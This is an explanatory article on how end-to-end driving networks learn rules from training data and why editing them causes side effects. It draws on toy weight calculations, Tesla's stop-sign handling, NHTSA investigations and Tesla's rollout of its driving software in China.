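# Diagnosing and editing what a driving network learned from its training data

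## How a learned driving policy differs from written rules

Automated driving software uses camera images and other sensor data to decide how a road vehicle should steer, brake and accelerate. For most of the field's history, engineers wrote the decision rules by hand as program code, such as "if the light is red, stop at the line". A growing number of systems instead use a neural network trained on examples of driving. Such a network is a learned driving policy, a mathematical function that maps sensor data to a planned path or control commands. It contains no written rules for red lights or traffic signs, so engineers have no line of code to amend when a new sign comes into use or the car handles an old one badly. To change one behaviour, they have to find out what it depends on, alter it indirectly, and then check that the rest of the driving has not become worse.

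### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older design is modular, with separate programs for perception (what is around the car), prediction (where those things will move), planning (which path to take), and turning the path into steering and braking. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, describe elaborate hand-written rules as the most common way to build the planner, but often ineffective because driving situations vary so much. The modules exchange results that a person can read, such as a box around a pedestrian. If the car runs a red light, an engineer can check whether the perception module reported the light and, if it did, read the planner's code. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists this traceability as a strength, along with being able to replace one module without rebuilding the others.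 The drawback is that an early mistake, such as a misread traffic light, carries through to all the later modules.

An end-to-end system turns raw sensor data into a plan or control commands in one program, and engineers train all of it together for the final task. Its inner parts mostly pass along long lists of numbers learned in training. An end-to-end system can also have separate perception and planning parts that are trained jointly, with readable outputs in between, as Chen and colleagues point out, so it need not be a single black box.

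According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), most deployed vehicles still use classical modular systems, while these mixed designs are beginning to appear in industry. Nebot and Berrio Perez, in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), see end-to-end learning becoming the dominant commercial strategy, and they treat Tesla's 2024 replacement of its rule-based code with a single network as the turning point. These claims are compatible because the first is about cars already on the road and the second is about where firms are heading. Which design is safer remains in dispute. The safety engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, finds end-to-end learning "seductive" for manufacturers and dangerous.

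The difference matters most when someone asks why a car did what it did. After a 2017 collision in which an Uber test car was not at fault, an industry analyst still wanted to know why the car had entered a blind intersection at 38 mph when traffic in the neighbouring lanes had stopped. According to an article on the World Economic Forum's site (2017), Uber probably could not answer even if it wanted to, because in a deep-learning system the decision not to slow down would be a complex state of a network rather than something prescribed by a line of code.

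### How training sets the weights

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chip maker NVIDIA set out to teach a car to steer without writing "if, then, else" rules about lane markings, guard rails and other cars. They mounted cameras behind a windscreen and recorded, with every image, how far the human driver was turning the wheel. They used about 72 hours of this driving to train a network that computed a single number from each image, the steering command.

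The network computes a steering command from an image using its weights, about 250,000 of them in this case. Each weight is a multiplier that sets how strongly one quantity inside the network raises or lowers another. Engineers choose the network's layout, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss function, which measures how wrong the output is. Bojarski and colleagues used the squared difference between the network's steering command and the desired one, averaged over the examples. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. A gradient step moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many times.

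Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions of human or expert drivers. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, training seeks weights θ that minimise the average of ℓ(π_θ(s), a), where s is a recorded situation, a is what the expert did in it, π_θ(s) is what the policy would do, and ℓ is the loss. The formula does not include traffic law, so the policy picks up a rule only to the extent that the recorded drivers obeyed it, and only through whatever in the images happened to coincide with their obeying it. The result can be a hidden dependence, in which a behaviour relies on a feature or a part of the training data that nobody specified and that ordinary tests do not reveal.

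Engineers still set rules of a sort through their choice of training data. Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA kept only the stretches where the driver was staying in lane, and added a larger share of curves to counter a bias towards driving straight. Because a policy trained only on good driving slowly drifts off the road, they also generated images showing the view from a car that was off-centre or at an angle, each paired with steering that would bring it back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road into another. The network learned to detect the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them. But the team could not cleanly separate the parts of the network that detected features from the parts that steered.

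Larger systems add a second phase of training. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, imitation produces a policy that drives like a competent human in common situations, and reinforcement learning then trains it for rare ones. The policy tries different actions, often in simulation, and gradient steps make the actions that earned a high numerical reward more likely. Further training of an existing network, on extra examples or on rewards, is called fine-tuning and is the usual way to change a learned policy.

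### What one new rule demands

Suppose a road authority introduces a new sign for a 10 km/h speed limit. In a modular car, engineers train the perception module to detect the sign and add a rule to the planner. In an end-to-end car, the policy has to learn both the sign and the response through training. It must respond to the sign at dusk, in rain and when a branch hides half of it. It must also slow down wherever the sign appears, including on streets unlike any in the training footage, and keep to the limit for as long as it applies.

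Rules also have exceptions. In a 2020 talk reported by the computer-vision company Roboflow, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, showed stop signs that do not require a stop, and others that apply only some of the time because they are attached to a school bus or a swinging gate, or held by a road worker.

Finally, an edit must not change any other behavior. Hand-written code comes close to ensuring this, since a line that begins "if the new sign is present" does nothing when the sign is absent. In most neural networks, by contrast, the output for any one input depends on all the weights, so a correction for one input can spoil others. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem and gives pedestrians in front of self-driving cars as a reason it matters. There are two usual workarounds. Retraining from scratch with corrected examples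 takes a lot of computation. A lookup table that overrides the network on known problem inputs takes little, but it fails when the same object appears from a different angle.

Model editing means making a targeted change to a trained network to alter a chosen behaviour or fact, without full retraining. Most of the research concerns language models. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an out-of-date model that names Theresa May as British prime minister and should be edited to name Boris Johnson. Such an edit has to pass three tests. Efficacy means the edit works on the case given, so the model answers "Boris Johnson" when asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" Generalisation means it also works on other forms of the case, such as "Who is the UK PM?" Locality means everything else stays the same, including the model's answer to a question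 about Messi's football team. The names vary between papers. Mitchell and colleagues use "reliability" for efficacy, and *MetaKE* (2026), which calls the three tests the "standard triad", uses "specificity" for locality.

The locality test is harder on a road than the Messi question suggests, because an exception to a traffic rule can closely resemble the case being edited. The stop sign on a school bus that is simply driving along looks almost exactly like the sign the car is supposed to obey. Mitchell and colleagues draw their locality questions at random, so nearly all of them are unrelated to the edit, and a random sample of road scenes would likewise contain few such close cases. The scoring method matters too, so a claim that an edit worked means little unless it comes with the test used. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) compared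 four editing methods on one set of facts. One method ranked first when scored on which of two given answers the model rated likelier, and last when scored piece by piece on whether the model's own top choice was the wanted answer.

### A sign the policy has never seen

A toy policy with three weights is enough to show why locality is difficult. It chooses a speed in km/h from three features of a sign, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

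speed = 50 − 10·round − 10·red border + 0·blue field

The car drives at 50 when there is no sign. It drives at 30 at a round sign with a red border, as the recorded drivers did. Its training data contained no other kind of sign.

The two tens come from training. If the 50 is held fixed, all three weights start at 0 and the policy trains only on the known sign, it first gives 50 where the driver did 30, an error of 20. With a squared loss, the gradient for each weight is twice the error times that weight's input, which is 40 for round, 40 for red border and 0 for blue field. Subtracting one tenth of the gradient changes the round and red weights to −4 each and the speed to 42. The next step lowers the speed to 37.2, and further steps bring it towards 30 as both weights approach −10. The blue weight stays at 0 because its input was 0 in every example. The same holds inside large networks, where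 the gradient for a layer's weights is the product of an error signal and the layer's input, as Mitchell and colleagues explain.

Roundness and redness contribute equally to the output because they always appeared together in the training data. Nobody chose this equal split. A round sign with no red border would get 40, and no test on the known sign would reveal this dependence on both features.

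The authority now puts up its new sign, which is round with a red border and a blue field and sets a limit of 10. The policy gives 30, the same as for the old sign, because its weight on blue is zero. To reach 10, the three weights together have to fall by 20. The smallest such change, measured by the sum of squares, lowers each weight by 6.67. Gradient steps on the new sign alone reach the same weights. The policy now gives 10 for the new sign, as intended. But the old sign shares two of the three features, so its speed falls by 13.3, and the car passes every ordinary 30 sign at 16.7.

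If the output for the known sign must stay at 30, any changes to the weights for round and red must cancel out. The smallest edit that meets this condition leaves both weights alone and puts the whole −20 on blue. Training on the old and new signs together gives the same result. This edit changes the weights more than the even spread does (the squared changes add up to 400, against 133), but it changes behaviour less, because the output for the known sign stays the same.

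| Sign | Before the edit | −6.67 on each feature | −20 on blue only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known sign: round, red border | 30 | 16.7 | 30 |
| New sign: round, red border, blue field | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| New sign, faded: blue at half strength | 30 | 13.3 | 20 |
| Motorway sign: blue field only | 50 | 43.3 | 30 |

Putting everything on blue also causes problems, as the lower half of the table shows. When the new sign has faded, the edit that protected the old sign does worse, because it relies only on blue, the feature that faded. Mitchell and colleagues found something similar in language models, where continuing to train on the old data alongside the edit improved locality but the edit still generalised poorly. The motorway sign is a harder case. It is a plain blue rectangle, as in much of Europe, and nobody had listed it for protection because the training data contained no blue. The car now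 slows from 50 to 30 when it joins the motorway. Adding the sign to the list would not help because, with the 50 fixed, no setting of the three weights gives 30, 10 and 50 for the three signs at once. The policy would need a further feature for "round, red and blue together", which it lacks.

So protecting old behaviour requires knowing which weights to protect. The toy policy makes this unrealistically easy because its weights have names. The 250,000 weights of the NVIDIA network are unlabelled, as are the roughly ten billion in Alpamayo, NVIDIA's later driving model. In such a network, the response to a blue field may be spread over many weights that also help process the sky or parked cars.

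### Side effects in trained networks

Sinitsin and colleagues measured how much a single edit affects a network's other outputs. They made a thousand separate edits to a ten-class image classifier with a 6.3% error rate, each forcing one picture to take a randomly chosen label. Ordinary gradient steps nearly always succeeded, but a single edit shifted the error rate over the whole test set by 3.8 percentage points on average. Edits confined to the first block of layers shifted it by 18.3 points, while edits to the third block, which also used a different rule for step size, shifted it by 1.8 points. The team found the best block by trying them one after another. Training the network from the start to be easy to edit reduced the shift to 0.9 points, but that method doesn't help with a network that has already been trained.

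Fine-tuning can do the same on a larger scale. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for it in models trained on general images and text and then fine-tuned for driving. They scored how many of the noteworthy objects each model mentioned in 1,000 pictures of rare scenes. The best of the driving models, RecogDrive-8B, scored 41.3, compared with 55.2 for its base model, so it kept about 74% of the earlier ability. The others for which they could make the comparison kept between 30% and 71%. Fine-tuning also raised RecogDrive-8B's score on questions about traffic from 42.4 to 45.5, so a developer who tested only that skill would have missed the loss. The object scores measure only descriptions, as judged by another language model, and a car might still steer round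 a rock that its model fails to mention. However, Mao and colleagues show scenes in which a model misses a kerb or rock and also plans an unsafe path.

*MindDrive* (2025) comes closer to adding one traffic rule. Its developers used reinforcement learning in a driving simulator to fine-tune a vision-language-action model, a network that takes images and text and produces both language and control actions. At first the training penalised only collisions. When they added a penalty for running red lights, the score for handling traffic signs rose from 56.9% to 58.4%, and the score for emergency braking rose by nine points. The score for overtaking, which the new penalty was not meant to change, fell from 71.1% to 57.8%. *MindDrive* attributes the fall to conflicting reward signals, and a further penalty for leaving the road or the route brought overtaking back to 73.3%. The scores come from 220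 short routes, with one figure per setting, so part of these changes may be due to chance.

When training continued beyond two passes of reinforcement learning, the share of routes that the car completed fell from 55.1% to 45.1%, which *MindDrive* attributes to catastrophic forgetting. To limit forgetting, the developers added a term to the loss that penalises any departure from the policy's earlier choices. Without a safeguard of this kind, the two-pass result was 46.7%. In the toy example, the term keeps every old sign near its old speed without anyone having to list the signs. It also resists the changes that the developers want, because it penalises wanted and unwanted changes alike.

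### Finding, changing and verifying

Adding a rule to a learned policy, or removing an old habit from it, raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can find the dependence, meaning the features, training examples or parts of the network that the behaviour depends on. For the toy policy, this would mean discovering that a round sign slows the car even without a red border. The second is whether anyone can change the dependence so that the edit has efficacy and generalises to faded signs and unfamiliar streets. The third is whether anyone can verify the change, including its locality, when the list of things that should have stayed the same is open-ended and does not include the motorway sign.

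A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. *MindDrive* recovered the lost overtaking by adding another penalty, without locating anything inside the network. Conversely, it takes a minute to work out exactly why the toy policy gets the motorway sign wrong, but no choice of its three weights will correct the error.

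## Tesla's stop-sign rule, first in code and then in training data

Tesla has twice had to make its cars come to a full stop at stop signs. In 2022, rolling through the signs was a coded feature with written conditions, and a single software release switched it off. By August 2023, the company was demonstrating a network trained on video of human drivers, who seldom stop completely, so it had to teach the full stop through the training data.

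### Seven conditions and one release

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's name for driver-assistance software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. In October 2020, Tesla added a "rolling stop" function in a release for a limited group of early users. The function let the car pass a stop sign without stopping. Tesla later explained it in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

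According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car rolled through a stop sign only if seven conditions held at once. The driver had to have switched the function on in the settings. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign, at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The software had to detect no relevant moving cars nearby, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car would come to a complete stop.

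Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided on 20 January to disable it. Tesla's notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, calls the recall proactive, although the decision followed these meetings. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. It planned to send firmware release 2021.44.30.15 over the air from early February, and to leave the function out of every later release.

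Tesla didn't need to research the cause, because it had designed the behaviour and could list what triggered it. The change was also easy to confine. The software could already make a full stop, so disabling the exception left that as the only behaviour at stop signs. The recall didn't help a car that failed to see the sign, which would be a fault in perception. The seven conditions all relied on perception working correctly.

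### Version 12 and the missing line of code

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a 45-minute drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of FSD. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the Autopilot software team, rode with him. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, Musk said that no line of code told the car to slow for speed bumps, give cyclists room or stop at a stop sign, because the system had learned to imitate human drivers from video. Version 11 had contained over 300,000 lines of C++, and version 12 had "basically none of that", a remark that Kothari credits to Musk and EVANNEX's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Test Drives FSD v12 in Livestream* credits to Elluswamy.

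At one stop sign, the car slowed down but crossed the painted marking without stopping. It also nearly ran a red light before Musk intervened.

During the drive, the two men explained why a network that copies people would roll through stop signs. According to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk said that barely 5% of drivers stop completely, and his companion corrected the figure to 0.5%. This is a spoken company claim, and neither Notebookcheck nor Kothari gives the sample size or explains how Tesla measured a stop.

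The 0.5% figure is also ambiguous. Kothari's version, that 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, could mean that drivers stop fully one time in 200. Notebookcheck's version, that 0.5% of drivers reach zero speed "at all stop signs", could mean that one driver in 200 stops fully every time. The second reading allows for many more full stops. Suppose Tesla watched each driver at ten signs, and every driver had the same independent chance of stopping fully at each one. For 0.5% of drivers to stop at all ten, that chance would have to be about 59% (0.59^10 ≈ 0.005), so full stops would be common in the data.

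Kothari adds that, according to Musk, Tesla "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. This could mean, for example, picking clips of full stops, giving them extra weight or generating simulated ones. Musk's general account of how Tesla fixes bad decisions suggests the first. Tesla Oracle (2023) reports him saying that when version 12 makes a bad decision, Tesla supplies more video of that situation, chosen from good drivers. The software that selects the clips uses both ordinary code and AI.

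### What an average driver does at a stop sign

A simplified calculation shows why the choice of clips matters so much. Take the first reading of the figure, and suppose that in 0.5% of clips the car reaches 0 mph while in all the others it passes the sign at 3 mph. The policy outputs one speed, v, and behaviour cloning trains it on squared error. Its average loss is

0.005 × v² + 0.995 × (v − 3)²

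The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which is at the average of the recorded speeds, 0.995 × 3 = 2.985 mph. The rare full stops lower the policy's speed by 0.015 mph. A policy that always stopped, as the law requires, would have a loss of 8.955, about 200 times the 0.045 loss of the policy that rolls through.

The developers have to change the proportions of full and rolling stops, because more video of the same kind would not change the average. In a set of 100,000 such clips, 500 show full stops and 99,500 show rolling ones. If each full stop counts w times in the loss, full stops make up 500w / (500w + 99,500) of the total weight. For that share to reach 90%, 500w must be nine times 99,500, so w is 1,791.

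| Weight of each full-stop clip | Full stops' share of the weight | Speed the policy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.985 mph |
| 199 | 50% | 1.5 mph |
| 1,791 | 90% | 0.3 mph |
| 19,701 | 99% | 0.03 mph |

Even at a weight of 1,791, the car still creeps. With squared error, no finite weight brings the prediction to exactly zero, so the developers would have to remove every rolling clip to get a full stop. If training minimises the absolute difference between speeds instead, the best prediction is the median, which is 3 mph for any weight below 199 and 0 for any weight above it. Many driving models avoid averaging by giving probabilities to several possible paths. Such a model, trained on the original clips, would give the full stop a probability of 0.5% and would never stop if it always took the likeliest path. These examples do not describe Tesla's actual training, and the company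 did not give its loss or weights on the drive.

### What reweighting can disturb

A weight of 1,791 makes the policy depend heavily on very few examples. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 617. The average over 100,000 clips is therefore roughly as reliable as one over 617 equally weighted clips. One full-stop clip with a wrongly measured speed does as much damage as the same error in 1,791 rolling clips. Showing the clip 1,791 times instead of weighting it has much the same effect, and the network may memorise the particular street.

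Whether people stop fully also depends on the situation. Suppose another car was near the intersection in 400 of the 500 full stops, but in only 9,500 of the rolling ones. The policy can see the other car, so it can learn a separate speed for each situation. With a car nearby, the reweighted full stops have almost 99% of the weight, and the policy predicts 0.04 mph. At an empty intersection, there are only 100 full stops and 90,000 rolling ones, so the policy predicts 1 mph even with the extra weight. The car would therefore stop when another car was nearby but roll through empty intersections.

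This hidden dependence resembles the fourth condition of the old rolling-stop function, which required that no moving cars be near. Tesla could delete that condition because someone had written it down. A test on busy streets would not reveal the dependence in the trained network. Once the engineers know that other cars make the difference, they can correct the balance by giving each full stop at an empty intersection a weight of 8,100, which brings that group to 90% as well. But estimating which clips a behaviour depends on is a separate research problem.

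The network also learns more from a clip than the speed at the line. If drivers who stop fully wait four seconds before pulling away, and the rest wait one, the same reweighting raises the average wait from about 1 second to 3.7, which might annoy drivers behind. The network can also become more cautious at give-way signs, or at stop signs that do not apply to the car, just as the edit to the toy policy slowed the car at an old sign with shared features.

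Reweighting the stop-sign clips also affects the rest of the training set. If the 100,000 stop-sign clips belong to a collection of 10 million, their share of the total weight rises from 1% to about 9%, which leaves a smaller share for motorways, car parks and everything else. The developers can prevent this by scaling all the stop-sign weights down together, so that each full stop has a weight of 180 and each rolling stop a weight of about 0.1. The rolling-stop clips then contribute much less to training on anything else they show, such as unusual intersections or cyclists at night.

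Evidence of such side effects at Tesla is anecdotal. cash.ch's *Warum Teslas Mitarbeiter den Robotaxis nicht trauen*, a German-language account of a Reuters investigation, describes how Tesla trained FSD before launching its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025. Former employees said that each update improved some driving functions and made others worse. One said the displayed figures on how often safety drivers intervened went up and down like the stock market. This pattern fits what happened to overtaking in *MindDrive* when its developers added a penalty for running red lights. But a Tesla update can change many things at once, and the employees' account doesn't link any specific decline to a specific choice of clips.

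### Instructions to the labellers

Besides selecting clips, a company can set a rule without coding it by telling the people who annotate its video what to mark. Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs* (2024) quotes at length from a September 2024 Business Insider report on Tesla's data labellers. In that report, seven current and former workers said that Tesla sometimes took a relaxed view of traffic rules. Some said they were told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs so that the system would not learn to obey them. One former worker understood the aim as a car that would "drive like a human would, not a robot that's just following the rules".

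InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* says that the report drew on interviews with 17 current and former employees. Neither Jalopnik nor InsideEVs includes a reply from Tesla. The accounts are therefore second-hand and one-sided, and they don't show how much the instruction affected the cars. A labeller who skips a sign withholds an example of obeying it but doesn't supply an example of disobeying it. The two articles also don't specify whether these labels were used for version 12 or for older software with separate perception.

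If the workers' account is right, Tesla trained the car to be stricter than most people at stop signs, because regulators insisted, but accepted what people do at no-turn-on-red signs. When the stop-sign rule was still code, a regulator could read it in a recall filing. An instruction to labellers appears nowhere in the car's software, and its only visible effect may be a car that turns when it should wait.

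The training data also depends on whose problems Tesla chooses to fix. According to InsideEVs, Business Insider reported in July 2024 that labellers were told to prioritise flaws experienced by Musk and by people who post videos of their drives. Those drivers' streets would then count for more in training than an average street. Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech* describes a similar but larger effort before public displays such as the Austin launch. Staff worked long hours mapping routes and training the software on specific hazards, which former employees said would be impossible to repeat widely. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters.

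### Red lights, wrong-way driving and an open cause

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE25012) into traffic violations by cars driving with FSD. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), estimates that the evaluation covers 2,882,566 vehicles. It counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. In the most common reports, cars ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. Six of the red-light cases were crashes that Tesla had to report under a federal order. In at least some incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely at the light and then driven on while it was still red.

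Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the fault might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there, but did not say how. Correcting the map of that intersection would change the car's behaviour only there, whereas training on new clips from Joppa could change it at any traffic light.

By 3 December 2025, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports that might be relevant. In the letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. For each relevant moment, it asked Tesla to state how the system classified the signals and lane markings, whether the classification was correct, whether map data conflicted with it, and what movement the system had planned. NHTSA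 also asked for the causes, the failure mechanism and every modification related to the problem. Tesla's answer was due on 19 January 2026.

These questions would help to separate three explanations for a car that runs a red light. It may have misread the light, relied on a wrong map, or recognised the red light and planned to go anyway. Only the last would closely resemble the rolling stops that version 12 copied from people. Even full answers might not show which explanation is right for an end-to-end network, because the part that draws a red light on the driver's screen may not be the part that moves the car. The screen could show the light correctly even if the plan did not take it into account.

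The investigation does not establish which component failed. Its stated focus is whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that the supervising driver cannot step in, which NHTSA could determine without knowing the cause inside the software. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded a different FSD case, about crashes in reduced visibility, to an engineering analysis, the next stage. Electrek reported at the time that PE25012 continued separately. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned PE25012 in October 2026 without reporting an outcome, and by early December no news had appeared of an upgrade, a closure or a recall.

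A fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, raises a similar difficulty. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's data confirm that driver assistance was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. But the headline doesn't specify whether it was FSD or Autopilot, the simpler system that comes as standard. Until we know which system was driving, the crash is weak evidence of how well a policy trained on human drivers has learned to stop.

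## Traffic signs whose meaning depends on the hour

In January 2025, as Tesla prepared to launch FSD in China, Musk told investors that bus lanes were "one of our biggest challenges" there. Cars may use these lanes only at certain hours, and a driver who enters at the wrong time gets "an automatic ticket instantly", as Hetzner reported in *Elon Musk’s dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China* (2025). The same sign can therefore require different behaviour at 8:30 and 10:00, although the camera image hardly changes.

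### Training without Chinese footage

Since version 12, Tesla has used an end-to-end network, which it normally trains on video from its customers' cars. According to Musk, the Chinese government did not let Tesla send such video abroad, and the US government did not let it train the network in China. His team instead used videos of Chinese streets from the internet, both to train the network and in Tesla's simulator, according to *Tesla earnings live updates*, a live blog of the investor call.

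Internet videos are poorer training material than fleet recordings. They usually lack the driver's steering and pedal readings, so engineers have to use the motion of the view to estimate the actions the network should imitate. They also rarely include a reliable time of filming. Without it, a clip of a car in a bus lane beside a sign that lists the hours could show the driver either obeying or violating the sign.

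### Fines in Beijing

Tesla released the software to some Chinese customers on 25 February 2025. The next day, the car blogger Chen Zhen posted a video of a night drive in Beijing. He got seven fines for the drive. Shine's *One night in Beijing* lists driving in bicycle lanes, crossing solid lines and going straight on from turning lanes. Carscoops reports that the car once mistook a bicycle lane for a right-turn lane at an intersection where a police car was waiting.

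The car review platform Dongchedi tested a Tesla Model Y against two Chinese cars. The Tesla committed 34 violations and needed 24 driver interventions, compared with 14 violations and 9 interventions for the Li Auto L7 and 14 and 12 for the Aito M9. Shine reports only these totals, without the length of the route or the kinds of violation. A car that misreads one kind of lane marking will repeat the mistake wherever that marking appears, so the violations may come from only a few distinct faults. The gap of 34 to 14 would probably not be chance if every violation were a separate event, but it is weaker evidence if many of them share a cause.

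Opinions still differed a year later, when Internet Info Agency (2026) found that some users praised the system for driving like a human, while many owners shared tickets for straddling lanes, running red lights and entering bicycle lanes. The agency did not count either group, and owners who get a ticket have more reason to post than owners who have an uneventful trip.

None of these reports gives direct evidence about the problem Musk described. The violations listed for Chen's drive do not include a bus lane, and a rush-hour restriction would not have applied at night. The fines suggest that the car handled Chinese lane markings badly, which is a simpler failure than getting the hours wrong.

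### Software, maps and missing data

The lack of Chinese footage is a plausible cause, but Chinese customers also received different software. Automotive World calls it a "feature-limited version" and quotes an owner, Lu Panpan, who complained to Reuters about "a knowingly restricted system". *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China* (Fan, 2025) reports that Tesla planned to warn customers that some features might work less well depending on the vehicle. A restricted version could have driven worse than the American one even with the same training data.

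Missing map data could also explain some of the errors, because a map that marks a lane as reserved for bicycles gives the car a second source when the network misreads the paint. In March 2025, unnamed sources told Reuters that the Chinese technology company Baidu had sent mapping engineers to Tesla's Beijing office. The Standard's *Tesla working with Baidu to improve assisted driving system in China* reports that they were there to integrate lane markings and traffic signals more closely with FSD version 13. Tesla denied this and said the two companies worked together only on map navigation, according to Yicai Global's *Tesla Reportedly Says Baidu Tie-Up Is on China Map Navigation, Not FSD*. If the sources were right, Tesla thought better maps would help, but that does not show how many of the violations came from missing map data.

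The two Chinese cars had 14 violations each, so the roads were difficult even for domestic systems. To separate the causes, a tester would have to repeat the route with the same software, changing only the map or only the training data.

### The 2026 rollout

The first release was a less advanced version of FSD, and its rollout quickly stopped pending regulatory approval, according to Reuters in The Standard's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough*. Engadget's *Tesla brings Full Self-Driving to China* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Tesla listed China among ten countries where supervised FSD was available. Segye Ilbo's *중국도 FSD 풀렸다… 한국은 언제?* added that Tesla was running a data centre in China and had set up training for Chinese roads. If so, Tesla no longer has to rely on internet videos.

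Wider deployment started only on 4 December 2026, under the name Tesla Assisted Driving. Reuters could not immediately identify the version. Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it's still hands-on* (2026) repeats a social media post's claim that it is 14.3.8, and reports that only cars with Tesla's newer computer qualify. Tesla warns in a notice that the system may fail to recognise traffic lights and road signs accurately, according to Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*. A better result from this version would not show how much local data helped, because the software and hardware have changed too.

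### Learning the hours from examples

Suppose a sign closes a bus lane to cars from 7:00 to 9:00 and from 17:00 to 19:00. To obey it, the policy has to read small digits from a moving car. It needs the current time as an input, because daylight gives only a rough idea of the hour. It also has to remember the sign, which disappears from view within seconds while the restriction continues along the road. Its training data needs to include examples of people driving before and after each switching time.

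An invented set of clips shows what happens without a clock. The clips are spread evenly between 6:00 and 22:00, so a quarter of them fall in the restricted hours. In those hours 1% of drivers use the bus lane, and at other times 30% do. Behaviour cloning without the time gives one probability for the whole day:

0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 30% = 22.75%

A car that always takes the likelier option never enters the lane. It would get a perfect score on a test that counted only fines, although it has learned nothing about the hours. If 80% of drivers used the lane when it was open, the average would be 60.25%, and the car would use the lane all day, breaking the rule at every rush hour.

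Adding a clock makes it possible for the policy to learn the bus-lane rule, but it may still learn to respond to traffic instead. The restricted hours are also the busiest, so "stay out when traffic is heavy" fits most of the recordings just as well. A policy that learned this would drive into the bus lane at 7:30 on a quiet morning. To rule this out, the training data must include empty roads during the restricted hours and traffic jams outside them.

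The switching time is also hard to determine from the data. Suppose the data contains one passing car every ten minutes on average. Only 30% of cars use the lane after 9:00, so the first one to do so appears about 33 minutes later on average (10 / 0.3). Until then, the examples fit a restriction ending at 9:30 as well as one ending at 9:00, because a driver who stays out of an open lane looks the same as one who is obeying the sign.

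This is only one sign, and many others are possible. If restrictions can start and end at any half-hour from 6:00 to 22:00, there are 33 possible times, which allow 528 different signs with one closed period and 40,920 with two. No developer could collect examples around every switching time on all of them. The policy has to learn to compare any sign's digits with the clock, and training will produce that ability only if the examples vary enough that memorising hours doesn't work.

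### The same rule as one condition

In a program, the rule for each closed period takes one line:

stay out of the bus lane if start ≤ time < end

The program fills in the condition's start and end times from the sign. The condition works for all 40,920 signs, including those that no recorded driver passed, and it switches at exactly 9:00. Weekdays and public holidays need a further condition and a calendar. A planner should also check when the car will leave the lane, because a car that enters at 16:58 may still be there at 17:00.

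The written rule doesn't prevent the perception module from misreading the sign. If the module reads 9:00 as 8:00, the program will send the car into the lane an hour early.

Engineers can also use a written rule to produce the demonstrations that real recordings lack. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) did this for 34 signs in a driving simulator. They counted a run as a success only if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Eight planners with no explicit access to the rules succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of cases. The researchers then added hand-written constraints to these planners, such as hard braking before a stop line, and kept the best successful drives. They fine-tuned PlanT-2, a planner that had learned by imitation, on 29,462 of these drives, about 1,000 for each type of scenario. Its success rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. In the group of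 scenarios that includes reserved bus and bicycle lanes, it rose from 0.7% to 90.8%.

To check that the planner was using the signs, Smirnova and colleagues removed the signs' identities from its input but left the signs in the scene as anonymous objects. Success on the same scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. The planner also had a dedicated input that kept showing the active sign and its posted value after the car had passed it, so the planner did not have to remember them.

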